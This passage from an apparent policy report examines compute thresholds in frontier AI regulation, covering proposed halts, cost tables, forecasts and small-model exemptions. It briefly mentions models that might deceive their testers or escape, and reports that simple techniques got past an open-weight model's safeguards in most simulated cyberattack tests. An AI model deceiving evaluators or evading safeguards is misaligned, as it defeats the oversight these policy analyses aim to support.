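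News reports differ on what order the plaintiffs want. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that it would stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. EconoTimes describes a narrower order, under which the companies could not develop or deploy systems more capable than their best ones on the day of filing, or let AI systems autonomously carry out or direct research towards such systems. The difference matters to downstream companies because, under the narrower order, OpenAI could still release a cheaper model that was no more capable than its existing ones, and a start-up could build on it.

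The order would bind only the defendants, so it would not be a barrier to entry in the usual sense. It could help a newcomer, which could keep improving its model while the five leaders could not. But the newcomer's investors might still hesitate, because a plaintiff who had won against five developers could sue the newcomer too.

State governments have asked for more limited orders. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. OpenAI responded to Florida's filing by announcing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.

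### A transcription company during a halt

The table compares these proposals with the speech-to-text start-up's model, again assuming a training run of 2.4 × 10^22 operations. For GPT-4, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Proposal | Where the restriction begins | Position of the start-up's model |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter (2023) | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 800 times below GPT-4's compute |
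| PauseAI | General models above 10^25 operations, 10^12 parameters or GPT-4's capabilities | About 410 times below the compute figure, and exempt as a narrow model |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Superintelligence, with no compute figure | Outside, because it does a single task |
| MIRI's draft: ban | 10^24 operations | About 40 times below |
| MIRI's draft: approval and monitoring | 10^22 operations | 2.4 times above |
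| Lawsuit of November 2026 | The defendants' most capable systems at filing | Outside, because the start-up is not a defendant |

Under most of these proposals, the company could therefore still train and sell its model during a complete halt at the frontier. This is most certain when the cap is high and narrow models are exempt, as in PauseAI's proposal. The company could then use hundreds of times more compute without reaching the cap, and it would be exempt even above the cap as long as its model only transcribed speech.

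The halt might still affect a start-up's business. A start-up that relied on a frontier model would have to wait longer for a better one, though so would its competitors. One that trained its own recogniser might benefit, because competing general models would stop improving.

Under a low cap, however, the start-up would need permission for an ordinary four-week run unless the authorities exempted speech recognition. At half their rated speed, its 64 chips would pass MIRI's lower threshold of 10^22 after about 12 days, at a cost of about $36,000. Most of the speech models discussed earlier fall between 10^22 and 10^24, though the original Whisper is below 10^22 by the rule of thumb and above it by the database's estimate. None reaches the ban at 10^24, so the start-up would need a licence but would not be prohibited from training. Still, supporters of frontier regulation usually promise to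 spare small companies this kind of permission rule.

MIRI sets its cap so low because better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed cap. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) addresses this problem by letting an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. If the agency began at 10^25 operations and cut the limit by two-thirds every year, the limit would fall to the size of the start-up's present training run in about five and a half years. By then the same algorithms might let the start-up train an equally good model with less compute, and an exemption for narrow models would protect it in any case, though a general-purpose start-up would not qualify.

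A parameter threshold can also cover models that take little compute to train, because a sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. It is right at PauseAI's parameter threshold, but its training used less than a third of the compute in PauseAI's other test. A sparse model of the same size that used only 10 billion parameters per token and trained on a trillion tokens would need just 6 × 10^22 operations, not much more than the start-up's run. The narrow exemption would again protect a pure transcriber, but perhaps not the meeting assistant described earlier.

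Controls on chips reach small companies more directly, because the same chip can train a speech recogniser or part of a frontier model. MIRI's draft would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. The start-up's 64 older A100 chips have about as much computing power as 20 H100s, so it could not keep them in its own office. Since the start-up rents its chips, the data centre would deal with the inspectors and would probably pass on the cost. If the rental price doubled to $4 per chip per hour, the training run would cost $172,000 instead of $86,000. The price might also fall, because companies that had stopped frontier training would have chips to spare, but they might use those chips to serve more customers. The overall effect on price is therefore hard to predict.

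Some proposals restrict methods as well as scale. Lorica asks whether a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training pipeline is engaged in recursive self-improvement, which some campaigners want to ban. If so, a ban with no compute threshold could apply to a start-up whose engineers let an agent tune their speech model. The lawsuit avoids this problem by naming its defendants and limiting its request to research on more capable systems.

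MIRI's draft would also restrict research into AI algorithms, since a more efficient training method could make a limit on compute ineffective. A speech company that discovered such a method might be unable to publish it or continue the work, even if its model was small. The US government would have trouble enforcing a restriction on publication. Mark and Scher expect courts to presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

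## Whether smaller models can safely be left out

A compute threshold exempts the speech-to-text start-up because its training run is tiny, and few people worry that a transcription model will help someone build a weapon. Small general models are harder to judge. A company that trained one with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American figure, would have no duties under the state laws, whatever the model could do. Whether that is safe depends on whether the dangers in question appear first in the models trained at the largest scale, which is the first premise of the case for regulating only the frontier.

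Even if dangerous capabilities appear first in frontier models, exempting smaller models could be safe for only a short time. The same capabilities may turn up in much smaller models months later, and the developers of those models would have no duty to look for them.

### Compute as a stand-in for risk

Training compute measures risk only indirectly. More compute lowers a model's average error, lower error usually brings more capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it malfunctions. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, concede that all three links are loose and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". For example, larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks. The link between capability and harm is even looser, because how much damage a model that can hack will do depends on how many people want to use it for an attack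 and how well their targets are defended.

They prefer compute anyway, partly because it tracks cost but mainly because a regulator can know it early. The developer's plan includes the compute, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained or count its users before it is released. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model less useful, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues also recommend compute as a first filter in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, though Heim co-wrote that article too.

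Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that compute is a rather poor guide to how capable models are in general, though a much better one at the frontier. A compute threshold can work without ranking models correctly, as long as the first model with a dangerous capability is above it. Setting the threshold some margin below the largest training runs helps, because the most capable model doesn't always use close to the most compute. For example, Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5.

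### Compute first, then tests

Heim and Koessler would regulate in two stages. A developer whose planned run exceeds the threshold notifies the regulator, protects the model from theft and tests it for dangerous capabilities. The results then determine what else the developer must do. If the tests find nothing worrying, it can drop the precautions it took at the start.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, gives the example of a regulator who could set a compute threshold above what GPT-4 used and below what people then expected GPT-5 to use. Developers would test whether each model above the threshold could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would also test for more speculative dangers such as self-replication. If that generation of models proved harmless, the regulator would raise the threshold before the next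 one.

Heim and Koessler add that a crude measure should trigger only duties that impose little burden and are easy to reverse. By that standard, compute alone can justify requiring a report or a test, but a ban on release should wait for the test results. A ban on all training above a cap, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, relies on compute alone. Its supporters can answer that a test after training comes too late if the model might deceive its testers or escape. The American state laws use compute to trigger the initial duties and leave most of the decision about release to the developer. SB 53, for example, doesn't specify a test result that would stop a release.

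When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether the law should regulate systems by their actual risks, regardless of how much computing went into them. Transformer objects that a regulator would then have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model, including thousands that predictably pose no such risk. It calls this "a death knell for many startups", because only the largest companies could afford the testing.

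The strength of that objection depends on what testing costs, and the computing is cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using 100 million tokens. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI makes ten attempts per model. It also sets 70 shorter tasks, allowing up to five attempts at each, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At the same price per token, a developer could run both sets of tests on a model for about $1,600, or 2 percent of what the speech-to-text start-up pays for its training run.

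The rest of the work costs far more. Somebody has to build realistic tests and know how to get the best performance out of a model, and experts have to judge the answers in biology. Transformer's argument is therefore convincing against making every start-up do what the frontier companies do, but much weaker against a short automated test that a government institute designs and offers to small developers for free.

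### Small models that perform like larger ones

The best-known academic critique is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere. It argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. One example is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the year before with more than 20 times as many parameters. By the rule C = 6 × N × D, training Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations and training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24, over five times as many. Hooker proposes setting thresholds relative to the models developers are currently releasing and combining compute with other measures of risk.

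Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker points to real problems but overlooks the threshold's limited purpose. Her example also compares models from different years. Meta had better data and methods than Falcon's developers had a year earlier, so the example is better evidence that a threshold goes out of date than that compute is uninformative at a given moment.

Dean Ball came to a similar conclusion from the economics of the industry. In his April 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he compared compute thresholds with American banking rules that depend on a bank's size. Banks want to grow even if growth brings more regulation, whereas AI companies would try to cut their compute costs even without a law, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Small companies, universities and Chinese developers short of chips have the strongest incentive. Ball's main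 example was a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one eighteenth of the parameters, though OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, so that ratio is based on a guess.

Ball thought this left legislators with two bad choices. They could keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, but then smaller companies would soon reach the same capabilities without supervision. Or they could leave it where it was and end up regulating much of the industry. He and Ramakrishnan later proposed regulating companies instead of models.

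Since then, developers have relied more on three techniques that weaken the link between a model's training compute and what it can do.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without bringing it near a compute threshold. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and improved mainly because Moonshot gave it much more reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by five to twenty. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 4 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, and the reinforcement learning improves the model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training would. The model then performs like one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and no such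 improvement. California counts the reinforcement learning, but the total is still only 2.4 × 10^25, less than a quarter of its threshold. Heim and Koessler did not expect the technique to let anyone skip several generations of models, because the leading developers use it on larger models.

Distillation can produce a more striking gap. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on written-out solutions from its large R1 model, solved 55.5 percent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition. GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent. The small model had taken roughly 10^24 operations to train, compared with an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o. The comparison favours the small model, because OpenAI had not trained GPT-4o to reason at length, but it still shows how little compute a developer needs to pass on a particular skill. Someone has to train the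 large model before anyone can distil it, so distillation is consistent with the premise that a capability appears first at the frontier, but it also shows how the capability then spreads to smaller models.

The third technique is to use more computing power when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or try a task many times. Training thresholds don't count this computing power. An attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 97 percent of the time. Repetition would not help a model that lacked a necessary skill, and AISI cannot tell from the stalled attempts whether the models lacked hacking skill or only lost track of what they were doing in a long task.

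Transformer suggests also counting the computing used for reinforcement learning and at run time. Counting reinforcement learning is practical, but counting run-time computing is not, at least for open-weight models, because the user decides how long to run the model after its developer has released it. Another suggestion, which appeared in versions of SB 1047, is to cover any model about as capable as those above the compute threshold. Transformer admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". It would also remove the main advantage of a compute threshold for a small company, which could no longer be sure it was exempt without testing its model.

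The experts Newsom convened after the veto took a middle position. In their final June 2025 report, they considered training compute the most attractive cost-based threshold, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. SB 53 adds a revenue test, but only to lighten the duties of smaller frontier developers. The law does not cover models below 10^26 operations, even dangerous ones.

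### Specialised biology models

Models trained on biological data are the hardest case for the exemption, because they may be dangerous without ever having been near the frontier. President Biden's executive order therefore set a separate threshold for them of 10^23 operations. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, one biology model was thought to exceed it. Evo 2, a model of DNA published in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. Its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, 22 times the biology threshold but only a forty-fifth of the general one. Although no compute threshold required it, Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, partly to make the model less useful for designing such viruses.

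Heim and Koessler doubt that a lower compute threshold would solve the problem. They distinguish tools for one biological task, such as predicting a protein's shape, from language models trained on biological sequences, which have many uses. Data quality matters much more for the specialised tools than for general models, and researchers have not established how the tools' capability grows with compute. The tools also need about a hundredth of the compute, so a threshold low enough to include the dangerous ones would include a great many developers. Compute thresholds might suit the biological language models better, but there was little evidence on those either.

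Many biotechnology companies could afford a training run of 10^23 operations, which costs about $360,000, and most of them would be looking for new drugs or enzymes. In this field, a compute threshold low enough to cover the risky models would therefore also cover small companies. A more targeted law, of the kind Anderljung and colleagues preferred for narrow models, could cover models of any size trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses, or require companies that manufacture DNA to check each order against a list of known threats. Checking orders would put the duty on a different industry and would work even if the customer had not used AI.

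### How far other models trail the frontier

For general models, the question is how long a capability takes to spread. Researchers usually measure this by taking an open-weight model's score and finding how much earlier a closed model first did as well.

Using that method, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index of general ability and found that, on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

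Hacking is the best-measured dangerous capability. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, and as well on the simulated attacks as one released nearly seven months earlier. In AISI's unpublished 2025 tests, the lag had been six to ten months. In October, Barry reported on GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, between two OpenAI models released in March and April, while the leading closed models had reached 171. They caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

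| Measurement | Ability | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 6 months (Ergo) |

A short lag in general ability does not guarantee a short lag in hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index at its release. But British and American government testers, whose results are in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it far weaker at cyberattacks. It scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

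Public tests may also make the lag look shorter than it is, since developers can train models to do well on them and the answers can leak into the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

These figures describe open-weight models, which are not necessarily small: Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. But a very large model can still fall below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Raschka lists Amazon's Ergo as a sparse model that uses 55 billion parameters for each token. To reach the threshold in pre-training, Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 70B. Ergo is about six months behind the frontier, yet it is probably exempt under all three state laws unless Amazon spent an enormous amount on reinforcement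 learning. It would pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations with about 30 trillion tokens.

There is less evidence on models that are small in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a single consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a compressed 32-billion-parameter model. Training such a model on 36 trillion tokens would take 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the European and American thresholds.

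The delay before a capability falls below a compute threshold also depends on how far above the threshold it first appeared. Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If a dangerous capability first appeared in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, an exempt developer could reproduce it after about 18 months. If the first model used only 1.2 × 10^26, the delay would be two months.

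### Using the delay

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, shows how defenders can use a delay of this kind. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone who downloaded it. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the researchers' simulated tests. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but Epoch AI's index also places GLM-5.3 only a little below Mythos Preview.

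A defender who finds a flaw first can lose much of the benefit if the fix takes weeks to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Some commentators think the delay is already too short to matter. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain and their closest intelligence partners that powerful hacking tools could no longer be kept out of the wrong hands. This was somewhat overstated when Uren wrote it in June. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the best closed American models. But the delay has not grown since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably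 to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model whose parameters came out in November performed about as well as a closed model from June. Moonshot had deliberately reduced the open-weight model's ability to write working attacks before releasing it.

Supporters of the filter can accept all of this, because they claim only that it gives early warning. Transformer's article explicitly sets aside the question of how to deal with a capability once it has spread to smaller models. As a warning system, a focus on the frontier worked well in 2026. The jump in hacking ability appeared in closed frontier models, and their developers and governments noticed it months before an open-weight model caught up.

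It is less clear that a law was needed. SB 53 was in force, but it did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Ball had argued in 2024 that a threshold covering only the largest companies would add little, since they already tested their models carefully. The best answer is that the next company to be first to a dangerous capability may be less careful, and that without a duty to report, outsiders would depend on that company choosing to tell them.

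A warning is more useful in fields where defences can be developed quickly. Software companies can fix a serious flaw within days or weeks, but the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. If a frontier model could give a novice real help in making a new pathogen and small models could do the same half a year later, that would be too little time to develop a vaccine. Legislators would then have a strong reason to extend the duties to smaller developers.

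They could do so without lowering the whole threshold. Once tests at the frontier had found a specific danger, a law could require developers of smaller general models to test for that danger alone before publishing a model's parameters. If an automated test were good enough, it might cost a start-up a few thousand dollars, whereas the full set of frontier duties could cost millions. The developer of the meeting assistant described earlier would have to run the test before publishing the model's parameters, but the developer of a model that only transcribed speech would not.

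## Whether a fixed compute threshold stays at the frontier

A fixed compute threshold can fall behind the frontier even if nobody amends the law. When President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, that was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. Three years later, it is a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The fourth premise of the case for frontier regulation is that the threshold stays at the frontier as technology changes, but a fixed number does not stay there by itself. For small companies, the important questions are how fast the threshold falls behind and whether anyone can correct it in time.

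### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's draft federal bill drew public attention to this problem in October 2026. David Sacks titled his post about the bill "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", according to 24/7 Wall St. He raised the figure again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said the proposed threshold is about a hundred times below the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. The rules would therefore reach smaller firms and independent developers, which could less easily afford the costs than well-funded laboratories. Sacks had argued earlier that smaller, focused models put pressure on the big companies by being cheaper and faster. If so, a rule that burdened their developers would also hurt the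 big companies' customers.

Sacks is right that the threshold of 10^25 operations is far below the frontier, though the largest training run of known size used 50 times that amount, not 100. But under the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, a developer has duties only if it also reaches $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. A start-up with $40 million in revenue could train a model well above the compute threshold and have no duties.

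The strength of Sacks's objection depends on whether the bill keeps that second condition. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthony Cimino of Anthropic called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". If the translation is faithful, Sacks is wrong about ordinary start-ups. If the bill covered every developer above 10^25, his objection would be strong. The framework would require a covered developer to publish a risk assessment every six months, hire an independent evaluator, run a security programme and test its own defences, and much of that work costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Cimino's reply addressed four main criticisms of the draft, none of them about the compute figure.

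Even with the size condition, Sacks's prediction could partly come true for established companies. As software firms add AI to their products, more of their revenue may count as AI revenue, and a firm with $500 million of it could easily afford a run of 10^25 operations. In time, the law might therefore cover many well-known technology companies that are far from the frontier, though no small ones.

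Anthropic based its figures on the compute it currently believes is needed to train a potentially dangerous model, and it expects that this amount may fall. Sacks fears that the threshold will cover companies whose models are harmless, while Anthropic fears that dangerous models will fall below it. Both could be right, because computing is getting cheaper and developers are learning to do more with it.

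### The price of 10^25 and 10^26 operations

The cost of a training run depends on how fast the chips work and what they cost to rent:

cost = p × C / (3,600 × s)

Here C is the number of operations, s is the number of useful operations a chip performs per second, and p is the price of renting the chip for an hour. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second at 40 percent of its rated speed. At $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. A run of 10^25 operations costs $14 million. The earlier figure of $360 million for 10^26 operations is based on the same rental price for the older, slower A100.

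*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If the rental price stayed at $2, the cost of a fixed number of operations would fall by 39 percent a year.

| Years from now | Cost of 10^25 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $14 million | $139 million |
| 2 | $5.1 million | $51 million |
| 4 | $1.9 million | $19 million |
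| 6 | $690,000 | $6.9 million |
| 8 | $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| 10 | $93,000 | $930,000 |

A mid-sized company that can spend $5 million on a training run could reach 10^25 in about two years and 10^26 in six to seven. The speech-to-text start-up, with its $86,000 training budget, would reach 10^25 in ten years and 10^26 in nearly fifteen. By mid-2031, crossing the American threshold would cost as much as crossing the European one does today.

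These dates are probably too early, since better chips usually rent for more and heavy demand can push up the price of old ones. If the cost fell by a factor of only 1.3 a year, the mid-sized company would need about four years to reach 10^25 and almost thirteen to reach 10^26. It would also have to pay for experiments and failed attempts before the final run.

A company won't train a larger model just because it can afford to. If 2.4 × 10^22 operations are enough for a good transcription model, cheaper chips only reduce the start-up's bill. But a company that sells a general assistant may have to increase its training compute every year to keep its customers, who will compare the assistant with the latest frontier models. Cheaper chips will bring that company to the threshold sooner.

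### Forecasts of how many models will cross

Prices show who could afford to cross a compute threshold. Kumar and Manning tried to forecast how many models will cross one. They first estimated how developers divide compute among models of different sizes, using 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

Kumar and Manning then projected the world's total computing for AI. The computing used to train the models in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate analysis of chips and data centres predicted 3.4-fold annual growth. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, for a central estimate of 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40 percent of this computing would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models, research experiments and other uses.

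Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the training share among models. In 2023, about 90 percent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest run each year would take between 5 and 50 percent of the total. They ran the calculation many times with different values to get a range.

| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
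|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast is for more models to cross these thresholds each year than the year before. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25. To reach the median forecast, that number would have to grow by almost 60 percent a year, and the number above 10^26 would have to nearly triple every year. Those counts are now about a year and a half old, so they are weak evidence of whether the forecast is on course. They do show that the number of models above a threshold can grow quickly, since 32 models followed GPT-4 past 10^25 in little more than two years.

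The forecast counts models, but the argument about market entry is about companies. Twelve developers had made the 33 models of June 2025. At the same ratio, 165 models would come from 60 developers, and the 81 models above 10^26 from about 30. Both developer estimates may be too high, because existing developers keep releasing new models. Even 30 companies would be more than the "handful" that supporters of the FRONTIER Act describe. Sixty would still be a very small part of Silicon Valley, but they would seriously increase a regulator's work, and Kumar and Manning warn that governments may fail to build enough capacity for it.

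A particular law could cover more or fewer models than the forecast suggests. Epoch AI's database leaves out obscure models, so the forecast probably misses some, especially those well below the frontier. But it also includes models that companies offer only in China, which neither American nor European rules would cover, and image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act.

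### Why a benchmark score gets cheaper faster

Another estimate makes the threshold seem to sink much faster. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about thirteenfold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If the cost of training compute fell thirteenfold a year, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $1 million in two years.

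But the estimate covers the cost of using a model, not the cost of training one. The cost of using a model falls when chips improve, and also when a developer makes a smaller model that does as well as an older, larger one. A smaller model needs fewer operations per answer, but it doesn't make each operation cheaper. The threshold is fixed at 10^26 operations, however efficiently a developer uses them, so poorer companies will be able to afford that much training only if computing gets cheaper.

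Better methods let a developer stay below the compute threshold and still build a model as capable as last year's frontier models. Open-weight developers have repeatedly done this within months.

### Ways to move the line

Legislators could set the threshold relative to the largest training run instead of at a fixed number. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that the rule would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. This median hardly grows over the period, unlike the count under a fixed threshold.

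If the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 operations, the relative threshold is a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25, and a run of that size costs about $69 million at the H100's price. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year while compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.65, the cost of reaching the threshold roughly triples every year. A small company would become less likely to cross it, even by accident.

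The drawback is that one developer's decision changes everyone else's duties. If a company carried out a training run of 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to a tenth of that, 5 × 10^26, and the law would stop covering rivals with models just below the new threshold, even though those models would be no less dangerous than before. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may keep secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and announce a new threshold once a year, so that companies would at least know the rule before they started training.

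A schedule written into the law would give more certainty. To keep the cost of reaching the threshold at $139 million, the threshold would have to rise by a factor of 1.65 a year, from 10^26 to about 4.5 × 10^26 after three years. With a limit in dollars, such as the $100 million in SB 1047, the compute needed to reach the limit rises automatically as prices fall. At the prices assumed here, a run at that bill's 10^26 threshold would cost less than $100 million after about eight months. From then on, the dollar limit alone would determine who was covered, and a model's cost is difficult to establish.

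A schedule depends on a guess about future prices, so lawmakers may prefer to let officials adjust the threshold as they learn more. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would review the threshold every two years and could only raise it. A start-up below 10^26 could then be sure that no official would lower the threshold to cover it. But at fivefold annual growth, the largest run grows 25-fold between reviews, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would equal only a 250th of it by the next review.

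Because officials can only raise the threshold, they also couldn't respond if a dangerous capability turned up in a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. Congress would have to pass a new law. Kumar and Manning note that the European Commission can move its threshold in either direction. That makes it easier to adjust the threshold as the danger changes, but a company planning a model just below it has less assurance that the model will stay exempt.

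Anthropic's framework proposes reviewing the whole coverage test at least once a year, with procedural and judicial safeguards against overreach by officials. It also suggests that a capability test might eventually replace the compute threshold. The draft bill gives officials less discretion, and Hashim calls it "remarkably rigid" because only Congress could strengthen its rules.

Provisions for updating a law are also politically weak because few people campaign for them. In comments on the draft report by the experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, LawAI predicted that California's legislators would leave such provisions out unless influential supporters pressed for them. It noted that the final text of SB 1047 had almost none. SB 53 includes a limited provision, which lets officials recommend new definitions but not adopt them.

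### Fixed and rising lines

None of these methods avoids the dilemma Ball described in 2024: a fixed threshold covers companies with less and less money, but raising it exempts models once thought dangerous enough to regulate.

The size of the problem depends on how fast methods improve. The table uses the earlier assumptions that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year and that chip costs fall at the rate given above. All four rows start at 10^26 operations and $139 million. The last column gives the compute that the strongest exempt model would have needed with today's methods.

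| How the line moves | Threshold after three years | Cost of reaching it | Strongest exempt model, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 10^26 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Rises to keep its cost constant | 4.5 × 10^26 | $139 million | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| Rises fivefold a year with the frontier | 1.25 × 10^28 | $3.9 billion | 3.4 × 10^29 |
| Falls to keep capability constant | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.1 million | 10^26 |

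The last threshold would be best at catching models that are dangerous by today's standards, but within three years a company could cross it for about $1 million, so it would cover many ordinary AI start-ups. A threshold that followed the frontier would exempt all these start-ups, but it would also exempt models far beyond any that exist now.

The fixed threshold does worse than the usual statement of the dilemma suggests, because it covers companies with less than a quarter of the money while exempting models equivalent to more than five times today's largest known training run. LawAI warned that a definition could cover too much and too little at once, and called this "a truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible, result". If methods improved more slowly and the necessary compute fell by only half each year, the strongest exempt model would still be equivalent to a run of 8 × 10^26.

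Raising the threshold is easier to justify for hacking, where companies can fix the flaws a model finds, than for biological weapons, where defences take much longer to develop. LawAI also expects that, after some experience, governments will be confident enough about certain systems to lift the duties that apply to them. This supports raising the threshold when tests and experience show that a generation of models is safe, but not merely because two years have passed.

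One objection to lowering the compute threshold is that doing so would also bring in companies with little money. Under the size condition in Anthropic's framework, if the threshold fell to 3.7 × 10^24 operations, a start-up that spent $1.1 million on its training run would still be exempt until it met that condition. But its model would be exempt too, even if it were as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

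## Measuring the company instead of the model

Anthropic's framework exempts small developers based on what they earn and spend as well as how much compute they use. Some critics of compute thresholds would drop the compute figure and measure only the company, but they disagree about how. Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies that spend heavily on AI research, while Appenzeller and Perault of a16z would use revenue. The choice matters most for a well-funded young company that spends heavily on research but has no revenue, because only the spending test would cover it.

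### A spending threshold

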